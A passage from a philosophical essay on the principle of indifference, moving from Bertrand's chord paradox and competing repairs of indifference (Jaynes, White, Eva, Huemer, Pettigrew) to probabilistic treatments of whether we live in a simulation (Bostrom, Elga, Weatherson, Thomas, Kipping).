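Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, agrees that applying indifference to events is dangerous, because our intuitions about which events are equally possible are unreliable. He applies it to *problems* instead. If we have the same state of knowledge in two problems, we must assign the same probabilities in both. So if the statement of a problem doesn't mention the size of a circle, and the problem has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on the size.

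To apply this to Bertrand's chord, Jaynes imagines someone tossing long straws onto a circle of radius $R$. Each straw that crosses the circle marks a chord, whose midpoint lies at distance $r$ from the centre in direction $\theta$. Three symmetries constrain $f(r,\theta)$, the probability density of the midpoint per unit of area.

*Rotation.* Two people watch from different sides of the circle and measure $\theta$ from different lines. The problem doesn't specify a viewing direction, so they have the same problem and must use the same density $f$. This is possible for every pair of viewpoints only if $f$ depends on $r$ alone.

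*Scale.* Draw a smaller circle of radius $aR$ around the same centre. Any straw that crosses it also crosses the large circle, and the two chords share a midpoint. So inside the small circle, its density must be proportional to the large circle's. Since the problem doesn't mention size, the small circle's density must also be a scaled-down copy of the large one's. Together, these requirements give

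$$a^2 f(ar) = f(r) \cdot 2\pi\int_0^{aR} f(u)\,u\,du$$

which has the solutions

$$f(r) = \frac{q\,r^{q-2}}{2\pi R^q}$$

for any positive constant $q$. The probability that the midpoint lies within a distance $d$ of the centre is then $(d/R)^q$. A chord is longer than the side of the triangle if its midpoint lies within $R/2$ of the centre, so the answer to Bertrand's question is $(1/2)^q$. A uniform density over distance corresponds to $q=1$, and a uniform density over area to $q=2$. The assumption behind the answer 1/3, that the chord's free end falls uniformly on the circumference, doesn't match any value of $q$. Straws that fell that way on one circle would fall differently on a smaller circle inside it.

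Translation moves the circle sideways by a small distance $b$. The problem doesn't specify the circle's position, so the moved circle must have the same density with the same $q$. A straw whose chord had its midpoint at distance $r$ from the centre now has it at distance $|r - b\cos\theta|$. The straws themselves haven't moved, so any set of straws that cross both circles must have the same probability whichever circle we use to describe it. Jaynes shows that this requires $q=1$. The reason is easiest to see with parallel straws on one side of the centre. Moving the circle changes all their distances by the same amount, and only a uniform density over distance stays the same under every such shift. The probability is therefore 1/2.

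Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths of the 128 straws that hit it closely matched the predicted distribution. Jaynes admits that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution. But any other distribution would vary from circle to circle, and it would take remarkable skill to toss straws that way.

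Shackel objects that Jaynes has replaced Bertrand's problem with a restricted version of it. Bertrand asked about a chord drawn at random without saying how to draw it. A person could fix a spinner to the rim and draw the chord along the line where it stops. The spinner is fixed to one circle, so there is no reason to expect its chords to have the same distribution on a circle slightly to the left. These chords are as random as Jaynes's, but the spinner gives 1/3. Someone who doesn't know whether the chord comes from a straw or a spinner knows less than someone who knows it comes from a straw.

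According to Shackel, the deeper difficulty is that chords have no natural measure. To be indifferent over a continuous set, we need to know which of its parts are equally large. We can compare parts of a line by length and parts of a surface by area, but a chord is itself a set of points, so we have to match chords with something measurable, such as their midpoints, and there are infinitely many ways to do this.

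The philosopher Louis Marinoff splits Bertrand's question into several, each of which specifies a way of generating the chord and has its own answer. Shackel gives the same reply that van Fraassen gave to Bertrand, that the principle of indifference was supposed to work without such information.

Drory (2015) challenges Jaynes's derivation. He uses the same rotation, scale and translation symmetries to derive each of Bertrand's three answers, and others, depending on how one imagines the chords being selected. If he is right, the symmetries give 1/2 only if we also assume that the chords are selected by throwing straws.

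Other problems have too many symmetries rather than too few, as in Norton's proof that ignorance can rule out every density. Jaynes similarly conceded that the wine and water problem leaves so much unspecified that no solution may fit all the invariances. He also admitted that he couldn't define the class of problems his method solves.

### White on evidence that only seems balanced

White's defence of the principle doesn't depend on finding the correct answer to any of these puzzles. It can be set out with the cubes. Let $L_1$ be an edge of up to 1 cm and $L_2$ an edge of 1 to 2 cm. Let $A_1$, $A_2$, $A_3$ and $A_4$ be face areas of 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 cm². Write $p \approx q$ when our evidence supports neither proposition more than the other. Anyone who derives the paradox relies on two claims about the evidence, $L_1 \approx L_2$ and $A_1 \approx A_2 \approx A_3 \approx A_4$.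 But $L_1$ and $A_1$ describe the same cubes, and so do $L_2$ and "$A_2$ or $A_3$ or $A_4$". Putting these together gives

$$A_2 \approx A_1 = L_1 \approx L_2 = (A_2 \text{ or } A_3 \text{ or } A_4)$$

If $\approx$ is transitive, our evidence supports an area of 1 to 4 cm² no more than an area of 1 to 2 cm². That can't be right, because the wider range includes the narrower one as well as other areas that nothing rules out. No probabilities appear in this argument, so White concludes that the principle doesn't cause the contradiction. At least one of the claims about the evidence must be false, even if we can't tell which.

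The weak point is the assumption that $\approx$ is transitive. Evidence can favour neither of two propositions because it supports them equally or because it gives us no way to compare them. Suppose a detective has an eyewitness in one burglary and a partial fingerprint in another, and can't say which suspect is more likely to be guilty. A second, fainter print strengthens the fingerprint case, but the detective may still be unable to compare it with the eyewitness case. The eyewitness case is then $\approx$ to the fingerprint case both with and without the second print, although the two versions of the fingerprint case are not $\approx$ to each other.

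We know nothing about how the factory chooses its cube sizes, so one would expect the evidence about them to be incomparable. This is a problem for White even if he sets the detective aside as a special case, because he still needs transitivity for the cubes. If $\approx$ includes incomparability, the chain above fails, the original claims about balance can all be true, and the principle of indifference still turns them into contradictory probabilities. White could restrict the principle to propositions that the evidence supports *equally*. That would make it safer, but someone without evidence could no longer use it to decide what to believe.

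### Eva and comparisons without numbers

Eva thinks a satisfactory version of the principle must treat all partitions alike, so he drops numerical degrees of confidence and asks only how a person's confidence in one proposition compares with their confidence in another.

Under the obvious version of the principle, someone without evidence should be *equally confident* in every cell of every partition. This is consistent, and amounts to Norton's account of ignorance. But they must then be as confident that a face has an area of 1 to 2 units as that it has an area of 1 to 4. Suppose they can have a free ticket that wins a million dollars if the area is between 1 and 2, or pay a penny for a ticket that wins the same prize if it is between 1 and 4. Eva assumes that nobody should pay to swap a bet on one proposition for a bet on another in which they are equally confident. On that assumption,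 they won't spend the penny, and Eva considers this refusal plainly irrational.

In Eva's own version, the person should make *no comparison* between the cells. Having no comparison isn't transitive, so the cube example doesn't commit anyone to treating the narrow range like the wide one. Eva adds the condition that anyone at least as confident in $p$ as in $q$ should be at least as confident in not-$q$ as in not-$p$. He then proves that a person with no evidence about any partition has exactly one permissible set of comparisons, the one given by logic. They are more confident in $p$ than in $q$ only if $q$ implies $p$ and $p$ doesn't imply $q$. So they are more confident in the wide range than in the narrow one, and they buy the ticket.

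Such a person can also learn from an observation $e$, by comparing $p$ and $q$ afterwards as they previously compared "$e$ and $p$" with "$e$ and $q$". In one of Eva's examples, either all the marbles in an urn are green or a tenth are, and someone draws a green one. Eva finds it compelling that "all green, and a green draw" was more plausible before the draw than "a tenth green, and a green draw". If so, the person should now be more confident that all the marbles are green than that a tenth are.

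That judgement assumes more than it seems to, since in terms of probabilities it holds only if "all green" was more than a tenth as probable as "a tenth green" before the draw. Someone with no view about how the two hypotheses compare isn't entitled to assume this, for the same reason that someone with imprecise credences can't simply drop the most extreme probability functions from their set. Eva is aware that supporters of imprecise credences may call adding the judgement cheating, since they too could learn if they were allowed to add it.

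### Huemer and explanatory priority

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes that we apply the principle to whatever comes first in the order of explanation. Suppose Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed is between 50 and 100 miles per hour. A uniform density over time gives a probability of 1/2 that she took at most an hour and a half. A uniform density over speed gives 2/3, because she would need to average at least about 66.7 miles per hour. Huemer prefers 2/3, since her speed explains how long the journey took, not the other way around.

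This also gives Carnap the justification he lacked. The proportion of black balls in an urn helps to explain which balls we draw, so we should be indifferent over proportions and derive the probabilities of sequences from that. With a uniform density over the proportion, drawing two black balls has a probability of 1/3 and each mixed sequence has a probability of 1/6, which are Carnap's figures. If we already know that half the balls are black and we replace each ball after drawing it, we have no unknown proportion to be indifferent over, so we don't mistakenly treat earlier draws as evidence about later ones.

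However, the order of explanation doesn't always settle how to measure the quantity that comes first. We can describe how fast Sue drives in miles per hour or, as runners do, in minutes per mile, and neither explains the other because both describe the same fact. But minutes per mile are proportional to the time the journey takes, so being indifferent over them brings back the answer 1/2. Wine and water have the same problem, because neither ratio explains the other. With the cubes, we would need to know whether the factory sets lengths or pours volumes of metal, which the example leaves out.

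### Indirect arguments for equal priors

Some philosophers support the principle without first saying which partition is correct. Richard Pettigrew (2014), in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, derives it from the aim of having accurate beliefs. A standard measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between a person's credences and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. If the credences in $n$ cells are $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and cell $i$ is the true one, the score is

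$$1 - 2p_i + \sum_j p_j^2$$

A cautious person might choose the credences whose worst possible score is lowest. The worst score occurs when the cell with the smallest credence is true. With $n$ cells, that credence can't exceed $1/n$, and the sum of squares can't be less than $1/n$, so the worst score is at least $1 - 1/n$. Only equal credences achieve this minimum. For Keynes's three countries, credences of 1/3 each have a worst score of 2/3, while credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 have a worst score of 7/8.

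This argument presupposes a partition. If we score only France and the British Isles, the same reasoning gives France a credence of 1/2. If we insist on the finest partition that a person's opinions distinguish, then someone who has never heard of Ireland should have a different credence in France from someone who has. A person may also reasonably reject the cautious rule, which evaluates credences only by how well they do in the worst case.

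John Wilcox argues that our confidence in any one outcome seems like it should fall as we add outcomes to the list of possibilities. The principle of indifference explains this, because it gives each of $n$ outcomes a probability of $1/n$, which falls as $n$ rises. A person who instead assigns the whole range from 0 to 1 to every outcome has the same range however long the list is.

The intuition is plausible if the new outcome is really new, for example if we learn that Keynes's stranger might be Belgian. But distinguishing England, Scotland and Wales gives us no reason to be less confident that he is French. To tell these cases apart, we must already know what counts as one outcome. Many unequal priors also give each outcome less probability as the list grows, so the intuition doesn't show that the correct value is $1/n$.

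Another argument starts from Lewis's *Principal Principle*, which says, roughly, that if you know the chance of a proposition $A$ is $x$, your credence in $A$ should be $x$. Your credence should still be $x$ if you also have *admissible* evidence, meaning evidence that bears on $A$ only through its chance. James Hawthorne and three colleagues argued that this principle, which many opponents of indifference accept, implies the principle of indifference.

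Their argument takes a chance $x$ strictly between 0 and 1 and a proposition $F$ that has nothing to do with $A$. They hold that both $F$ and "$A$ if and only if $F$" are admissible. If $f$ is your credence in $F$, then

$$P(A \mid A \leftrightarrow F) = \frac{xf}{xf + (1-x)(1-f)} = x$$

and this is true only if $f = 1/2$. The reasoning closely resembles White's coin puzzle, with $A$ in the place of heads and $F$ in the place of $q$.

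The blog post *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* rejects the claim that "$A$ if and only if $F$" is admissible. Suppose two independent devices have chances of 0.3 and 0.9 of lighting up. Learning that either both lit up or neither did raises the probability that the first lit up from 0.3 to about 0.79, because the second probably did. The post also points out that, without evidence, the chance that a uranium sample decays within an hour could have any value from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence in the decay is an average of these chances satisfies the Principal Principle, and the average needn't be 1/2.

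Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the Principal Principle revisited*, construct a small counterexample with three possible worlds, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which have probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. In $a$ and $b$, the chance of $a$ is 1/3 and the chance of $b$ is 2/3. In $c$, the chance of $c$ is 1. Given that one is in $a$ or $b$, the probability of $a$ is 1/3, as the Principal Principle requires, and the other cases are easy to check. Yet every proposition's probability is a whole number of sevenths, so none is 1/2.

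Hawthorne and his colleagues could reply that their argument doesn't apply to this example. It requires a proposition $F$ whose probability stays the same when we learn the chance of $A$, and here learning that we are in $a$ or $b$ changes the probability of every proposition that could be either true or false. Wroński and colleagues answer that the reply would have to work for every such counterexample, and they see no reason why it should. It doesn't work for the two devices, because they are independent and someone certain of both chances satisfies the Principal Principle while assigning probability 0.9 to the second one lighting up. So the Principal Principle does not imply the principle of indifference, and the devices show this more directly than the three worlds do.

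### Applying the repairs to simulated worlds

Keynes's rule excludes the partition into "simulated" and "base-level". A simulated world may have depth 1, depth 2 and so on, and these are alternatives of the same form as depth 0, so "simulated" is like "not a spade". This rules out reaching 1/2 by simple indifference, but doesn't give us another number. If depth has no limit, equal priors over depths are impossible, unless we follow de Finetti and give the base level a probability of 0. If limited computing power kept every simulation to a depth of at most 3, there would be four depths, and the base level would get 1/4. But we could also divide simulated worlds by who runs them and why, and base-level worlds by their laws of nature, and there is no obvious place to stop dividing.

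Jaynes's method would need a transformation that exchanges simulated and base-level worlds without changing the problem. Exchanging the words "wine" and "water" leaves von Mises's problem unchanged, but exchanging simulated and base-level worlds changes this one, because only a simulated world depends on a machine in another world. The morning at the desk is the same in both, but that makes the person's observations symmetric, not the hypotheses. Without a suitable transformation, the method gives no answer.

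If White is right, our evidence can't be evenly balanced both between "simulated" and "base-level" and between the four depths. He doesn't say which balance to give up. Eva's version doesn't rank "simulated" against "base-level" either. Its only comparisons follow from logic, for instance that "simulated" is more plausible than "depth 2". Even a message in the sky that is a thousand times more probable in a simulation would make "simulated" more probable than "base-level" only for someone who already thought it more than a thousandth as probable.

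The arguments from accuracy and from the number of outcomes do give probabilities, but the probability of the base level still depends on how many cells we list. Hawthorne and his colleagues limit their conclusion to logically simple propositions, but Wroński and colleagues complain that they never explain what "logically simple" means. If "depth 1", "depth 2" and "depth 3 or more" all counted as simple and met the argument's other conditions, each would get probability 1/2, and the total would exceed 1.

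Huemer's proposal gets further, because here there is an order of explanation. A simulated world exists because a machine in another world computes it, and if there is a base level, every such chain of explanation ends there. We should therefore be indifferent over what the base-level world is like and let the simulations follow from that. Suppose there are only two possible base-level worlds, one with no simulations and one with a single simulation in which everyone has an exact duplicate. Each gets a probability of 1/2. With more realistic possibilities, we would have to decide how to divide them, perhaps by the amount of computing power or by its logarithm, and the partition problem would return. The proposal is incomplete even in the two-world case, because if the world with the simulation is the actual one, knowing what explains the simulation doesn't tell anyone whether they are inside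 it.

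## The view that simulated and unsimulated observers should be counted equally

Huemer's proposal is incomplete for worlds that contain both a person at the base level and an exact simulated duplicate. One way to complete it is to count the two observers equally. Neither can tell from experience which one is simulated, so each should assign a probability of 1/2 to being the simulated one. This still applies indifference, but to the inhabitants of a single world rather than to possible worlds.

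### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom applies this idea to whole populations. He assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the structure of a human brain in enough detail, for instance down to individual synapses. He estimates that simulating the mental life of everyone who has ever lived would take between $10^{33}$ and $10^{36}$ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about $10^{42}$ operations per second, so it could run this simulation in one second using a millionth of its capacity. He calls such a simulation an *ancestor-simulation*, and a civilisation with this kind of technology *posthuman*.

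Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, $f_I$ the fraction of posthuman civilisations that want to run ancestor-simulations, and $N_I$ the average number that those civilisations run. If each simulated history contains as many people as an original one, the fraction of all people who are simulated is

$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P f_I N_I}{f_P f_I N_I + 1}$$

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, that one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations, and that each interested civilisation runs a million of them. The product $f_P f_I N_I$ is then 100, and about 99% of people are simulated. Since $N_I$ could be far larger than a million, the simulated fraction stays low only if $f_P$ or $f_I$ is close to zero. So at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations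 run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki published a correction to the argument in 2011.

So far this is arithmetic about populations. To say anything about one particular person, Bostrom needs what he calls a "bland" principle of indifference:

$$P(\text{simulated} \mid f_{sim} = x) = x$$

If you know that 99% of people like you are simulated, and nothing you know suggests that your experiences are more typical of one group than the other, you should be 99% confident that you are simulated. Bostrom compares this to a stretch of junk DNA that a known percentage of people carry. If it has no noticeable effects and you haven't been tested for it, your credence that you carry it should equal that percentage, even though the carriers all have different minds and lives. He adds that if everyone used this principle to bet on whether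 they are simulated, almost everyone would win.

Bostrom argues that his principle avoids Bertrand's paradox because it covers only hypotheses about which observer you are. This also limits what it can do. If $w$ stands for a possible world and $f_{sim}(w)$ for the fraction of its people who are simulated, then

$$P(\text{simulated}) = \sum_w P(w)\, f_{sim}(w)$$

The bland indifference principle sets the probability of being simulated given a particular world, but not the probability of that world. Suppose that either nobody is simulated or 99% of people are. Two people who both follow the principle can then disagree about whether they are simulated. If one finds the two worlds equally probable, she should give 0.495 to being simulated, while if the other gives the second world a probability of only 1/10, he should give 0.099.

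Bostrom does suggest a prior over worlds at the end of his paper, where he says it seems sensible to divide one's credence roughly evenly between the three alternatives. This makes it about 1/3 probable that we are simulated. In a later reply to a critic, he stresses that he argued only that one of the alternatives is true, and says he believes we are probably not simulated. The even division doesn't follow from the bland principle, because the alternatives are about what the world is like. It is an application of ordinary indifference, so it depends on how the alternatives are divided. If we merged the first two into "there are few simulations", an even division would give the third a probability of 1/2.

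### Dr Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines that Dr Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, learns that someone has made a duplicate of him whose experiences are exactly like his own. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should be equally confident that he is the duplicate and that he is Dr Evil. If the duplicate's makers were going to punish it unless it gave up Dr Evil's plans, he would therefore have a strong reason to give them up himself.

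Someone who knows who he is can stop knowing it when he learns something new. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) mention a more familiar case, in which a person who is certain of the time learns that their watch is broken.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, sets out Elga's rule and the argument for it. The rule gives equal credence to two positions in the *same* world if someone would have indistinguishable experiences in them. The positions can belong to one person at different times. Suppose O'Leary is locked in the boot of his car and knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first waking. When he wakes, he should give credence 1/2 to its being one o'clock.

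In Elga's argument, a man called Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will duplicate him and his surroundings overnight. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake with indistinguishable experiences. To show that each should assign probability 1/2 to being Al, Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and duplicate Al however it lands.

Whoever wakes knows that the coin's chance of landing heads is 0.1, so he should assign heads that probability. Learning that he was Al would give him no evidence about the coin, so "Al and tails" must be nine times as probable as "Al and heads".

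Elga next imagines that the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. He argues that whoever wakes should still give heads a probability of 0.1, because he has learned nothing relevant to the toss. In the original case, where both wake, someone would have the same information if he learned that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. So "duplicate and tails" must also be nine times as probable as "Al and heads".

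This makes "Al and tails" and "duplicate and tails" equally probable. Tails has a probability of 0.9, so they get 0.45 each. "Al and heads" gets a ninth of 0.45, or 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "duplicate and heads". The probabilities of the two cases in which he is Al add up to 1/2.

Elga's argument is doubtful at the step where only one person wakes. That person knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. As in Hawthorne's argument from the Principal Principle, this leaves his credence in heads at 0.1 only if his credence in being Al was exactly 1/2 before he took account of the researchers' rule for choosing who wakes. If he began 90% confident that he was Al, waking should raise his credence in heads to 1/2. So Elga can treat waking as irrelevant to the coin only if being Al and being the duplicate already deserve equal credence, which is what he set out to prove. Elga could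 reply that Al knew the night before that someone would wake with just these experiences, so waking gives him no new evidence. But Al also knew then that he was Al, and losing that knowledge may change his credence in heads too.

### Weatherson's objections

Weatherson thinks that waking should dilate Al's credence in heads, as in White's coin puzzle. In his own example, a gambler rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. If a neighbour who knows nothing about horses learns that the gambler has won, her credence about how the die landed should become as indefinite as her credence about the race.

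On this view, we can treat the original and the duplicate alike without giving each a probability of 1/2. Al could assign the same range of credences, such as 0.2 to 0.8, to being either one. Weatherson thinks we need good reasons to assign a precise probability. A roulette player has such reasons for giving every slot the same probability, but Al has no comparable reasons for assigning a precise probability to being the original or the duplicate.

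Some of Weatherson's other objections arise only in unusual populations. Suppose Dakota has been copied until there are a thousand of her, each in a cell whose colour differs slightly from the next, running from green through blue, red and yellow back to green. If neighbouring colours are indistinguishable, Elga's rule requires each Dakota to give equal credence to being in any two neighbouring cells, and therefore to being in any of the cells. A Dakota who can see green walls would then have to think she is just as likely to be in the red cell as in the green one. Weatherson suggests repairing the rule by counting two positions as alike only if they are indistinguishable from all the same positions.

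Another objection concerns a captor who rolls a fair die to decide whether to torture Odysseus. If he rolls a six, he tortures him. Otherwise, he releases him, makes two duplicates of him as he was on arrival, and rolls again. If he now rolls a six, he tortures both duplicates. Otherwise, he releases them and makes two duplicates of each, and he continues like this until he rolls a six. How likely is torture for someone who has just heard these rules?

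Whichever Odysseus he is, his own roll has a 1/6 chance of being a six. But he can also reason from how many Odysseuses there will ever be. If there is only one, that one is tortured. If there are three, two of them are, and if there are seven, four are. The proportion is always more than half. So his probability of being tortured is 1/6 if he divides the possibilities by which Odysseus he is, and more than 1/2 if he divides them by the total number.

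Weatherson traces this conflict, which resembles partition inconsistency among observers, to the mere possibility that the captor never rolls a six and keeps making duplicates forever. The conflict therefore doesn't arise in a world that is certain to contain only finitely many people.

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson had already found a problem that does arise in finite worlds. Suppose a woman has just stubbed her toe in a particular way while drinking beer, watching baseball and thinking about the simulation argument, an experience almost nobody else has had. Weatherson calls someone a "suman" if they are unsimulated and have had this experience, or simulated and haven't. Because the experience is so rare, nearly all simulated people are sumans. If more than 90% of people are simulated, more than 85% are sumans.

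The woman doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman either. If she applies the bland principle to both, she gets a probability of more than 0.9 for being simulated and more than 0.85 for being a suman, and so more than 0.75 for being both. But nobody who has stubbed a toe in that way is both, so she would have to be less than 25% confident that she has just done so, although she remembers it clearly.

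The obvious reply is that her sore toe is relevant to whether she is a suman but not to whether she is simulated. Weatherson agrees that the two properties differ, but he wants a reason to believe that her experiences are irrelevant to being simulated. Having no reason to think they are relevant isn't enough, because one could argue in the same way that they are irrelevant to being a suman. Bostrom's DNA example is easier in this respect because a geneticist can check whether carriers differ noticeably from other people, while nobody can check this for simulated people.

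Elga's narrower rule avoids the problem. If all the people someone might be are exact duplicates, they have all had the experience, so a "suman" among them is just an unsimulated person. But the rule covers much less, because ancestor-simulations would be full of people broadly like us, with few, if any, exact duplicates.

### Thomas and the expected number of simulations

Even with the bland principle, Bostrom's argument can show that we are probably simulated only if we have reason to think that most people are. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, doubts that such a reason would be easy to find. If we live in a simulation, we have never seen the base level, so we know little about how many people live there or how many simulations they run.

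Thomas therefore asks what we should expect if we are not simulated. In that case, our physics and computers are those of the base level, so we can use what we know about them to estimate how many simulations people will run. He counts only people who live on something like 21st-century Earth. His central premise is that if we are unsimulated, the *expected* ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high. This can be true even if there will probably be no simulations. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million simulated people for each unsimulated one is enough to make the expected ratio 1,000.

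Thomas also needs a version of Bostrom's principle, which he calls *calibration*. If all you know is that you belong to a group with $r$ simulated people for each unsimulated one, the odds that you are simulated are $r$ to 1. From this he proves that

$$\frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{unsimulated})} \geq E(\text{ratio} \mid \text{unsimulated})$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value.

An example from Thomas's working paper *Simulation Expectation* (2021) shows why. Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, there is a 0.9 probability that nobody like you is simulated, and a 0.1 probability that there are 100 simulated people like you for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 10. You are nine times as likely to be unsimulated in a world without simulations as to be unsimulated in a world with them. But in a world with simulations, you are 100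 times as likely to be simulated as not. The three possibilities therefore have weights of 9, 1 and 100, so the odds that you are simulated are 100 to 10, which equals the expected ratio. The odds could be higher, since there may also be worlds in which everybody like you is simulated.

In the example, 0.1 is the probability of many simulations *given that you are unsimulated*, and Thomas concludes that the probability that you are simulated is at least 10/11. If 0.1 were instead the unconditional probability of the world with simulations, the probability that you are simulated would be $0.1 \times 100/101$, or about 0.1. Calibration holds on both readings, so treating observers equally doesn't decide between them.

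Thomas has a good reason to start from the conditional probability, because our evidence about computing power bears on it most directly. But starting there commits him to a strong view about the world, since it gives the world with simulations a weight of 101 out of 110, or about 0.92, before anyone has settled whether you are simulated.

Thomas also has to assume that we know little else that is relevant. Suppose our universe really is vast and mostly lifeless, while simulators save computing power by making their worlds only look that way. If what we know counts as evidence, unsimulated people have evidence that simulated people lack. We could restrict the group to people in universes that really are vast and mostly lifeless, but then it would contain few simulated people. Thomas suggests that the evidence may consist only of how the universe *appears*, or that we can't know it is vast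 if simulated people are likely to be common. He admits that he has no compelling argument for the second suggestion.

### Thirteen worlds

A known hierarchy makes the differences between these views easier to see. Suppose the inhabitants of a base-level world run three simulations, the inhabitants of each of these simulations run three more, and the inhabitants of those nine run none. Suppose also that all $1 + 3 + 9 = 13$ worlds have the same number of people. How probable is it that you live at the base level?

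| What gets equal probability | Cells | Probability of the base level |
|---|---|---|
| The types "base-level" and "simulated" | 2 | 1/2 |
| Depths 0, 1 and 2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Worlds | 13 | 1/13 |
| Observers | 13 equal groups | 1/13 |
| Worlds that run no simulations | 9 | 0 |

Bostrom would count observers and answer 1/13, if nothing you know makes your experiences more typical of one level than another. He would reject the partitions by type and depth because "simulated" and "depth 2" are categories containing very different numbers of people, not individual observers you might be. Thomas would also answer 1/13, since there are twelve simulated people for each unsimulated one.

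Elga's rule gives 1/13 if each world contains exactly one person with your experiences. If only the base level and one simulation each contain one such person, it gives 1/2, however many other people there are. If nobody else shares your experiences, the rule doesn't apply.

Weatherson would not require any of these numbers. If the thirteen people were exact duplicates, his 2005 paper would have you assign the same range of probabilities to being each of them. For people who are merely similar, he argues in *Are You a Sim?* that you could rationally be very confident that you are unsimulated, even if you knew that most people like you are simulated.

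Restricting the count to worlds without simulations makes sense only for someone who knows that their own world never runs any. We know at most that ours hasn't run any so far, and that was once true of the base level too. Someone who knows that their world *does* run simulations can narrow the thirteen worlds down to four, the base level and the three directly below it, so their probability of being at the base level rises from 1/13 to 1/4. Thomas describes a larger hierarchy, with 100 simulations at each step instead of three, in which about 99% of the worlds contain no simulations. He uses it to show that finding simulations in our world needn't make it more likely that we are simulated.

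Counting worlds and counting observers give the same answer here only because the worlds have equal populations. Bostrom points out that someone might simulate one person's life in full and everyone else only crudely. Such simulations would have to be about 100 billion times as common as ancestor-simulations before most simulated people lived in one. Someone who counted worlds instead would conclude that a simulated person probably lives in one even if they only slightly outnumbered ancestor-simulations.

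Counting observers equally also requires a choice about what counts as one observer. Suppose that people at the base level live for 80 years and each simulation runs for only eight. The base level then has 1/13 of the people but about 45% of the total time lived, because its people live 80 years for every 96 lived in the twelve simulations combined. O'Leary's two awakenings suggest that Elga would count moments, and Thomas says that frequencies have to be weighted by time. This is a smaller version of the partition problem. It doesn't arise for exact duplicates with lives of the same length, but it does for the varied populations in Bostrom's argument.

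### Can nested simulations hold that many people?

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, also count people, but they doubt that simulated people would outnumber unsimulated ones. They start with a formula that multiplies uncertain factors, much like the Drake equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy. The number of simulated people per unsimulated person is $f_{Civ} f_{Ded} R$, where $f_{Civ}$ is the fraction of people in a civilisation's history who have access to extremely advanced computers, $f_{Ded}$ is the share of that computing power devoted to simulating conscious beings, and $R$ is the number of brains that each person with such access could simulate.

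$R$ could be enormous. By their estimate, a computer with the mass of a human brain could simulate about $10^{25}$ brains using a billionth of the computing power physics allows. If $R$ is that large, nearly everyone is simulated unless $f_{Civ}$ or $f_{Ded}$ is extremely small, which is also Bostrom's conclusion.

They then add two costs. A simulation has to include an environment as well as brains, so let $C$ be the cost of a person's environment as a multiple of the cost of their brain. Computers also waste effort, so let $e$ be the number of operations completed inside the simulation for each physical operation outside it. The ratio of one level's population to that of the level above becomes

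$$q = \frac{f_{Civ} f_{Ded} R\, e}{1 + C}$$

If simulated people also build advanced computers and run simulations, those computers are part of the simulated environment, and the machine outside the simulation has to perform their computations. $C$ is therefore at least $f_{Civ} f_{Ded} R$, so $q$ must be less than $e$.

Suppose a civilisation has enough computing power to simulate a million brains for each person in its history. If the people it simulates each use that much computing power too, simulating one of them takes more than a million brains' worth. The civilisation can then simulate fewer than one person for each of its own members.

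If every level is smaller than the one above by the same factor, simulated people make up less than a fraction $q$ of the total, and therefore less than $e$. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think that $e$ is probably below 1/2, because even an advanced quantum computer would probably need more than two physical operations for each simulated one. They conclude that most people are probably unsimulated. If each level in the thirteen-world hierarchy held 40% as many people as the level above, the base level would have about 64% of the people, even though it is only one of the thirteen worlds.

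This corrects the idea that nesting can only add more simulated people, but the bound depends on simulated civilisations reaching the stage at which they run vast computers of their own. Bostrom raised the possibility that simulators would end a simulation just before that point, and a simulation of the past could stop earlier. Each person in those simulations would require much less computing power. In the example with a million brains per person, a civilisation that used 1% of its capacity for such simulations could run thousands of simulated people for each of its members, even with generous allowances for the environment and for waste. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard acknowledge that they couldn't reach their conclusion without the recursive assumption. They also treat the fraction of simulated people as only a baseline, to be adjusted for other evidence such as how consistently our world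 behaves.

### Kipping and the prior over hypotheses

In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, the astronomer David Kipping (2020) gets a figure near one half without estimating populations. He objects that people who call it almost certain that we are simulated have assumed that simulations exist. He merges Bostrom's first two alternatives into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs simulations with conscious inhabitants. The other hypothesis is that a base-level civilisation does run them, and that there are $N$ simulated worlds in all. Both hypotheses predict that we find ourselves in some kind of reality, so he treats our existence as no evidence for either and gives each a prior of 1/2.

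If there are no simulations, we are certainly at the base level. If there are, Kipping counts worlds equally, so the probability is $1/(N+1)$. Averaging over the two hypotheses gives

$$P(\text{base}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(N+1)}$$

If the hypothesis with simulations is the thirteen-world hierarchy, $N$ is 12 and the base level has a probability of 7/13, or about 0.54. With a million simulations, the probability is very slightly more than 1/2. The formula never gives less than 1/2, so Kipping concludes that we are slightly more likely than not to be at the base level.

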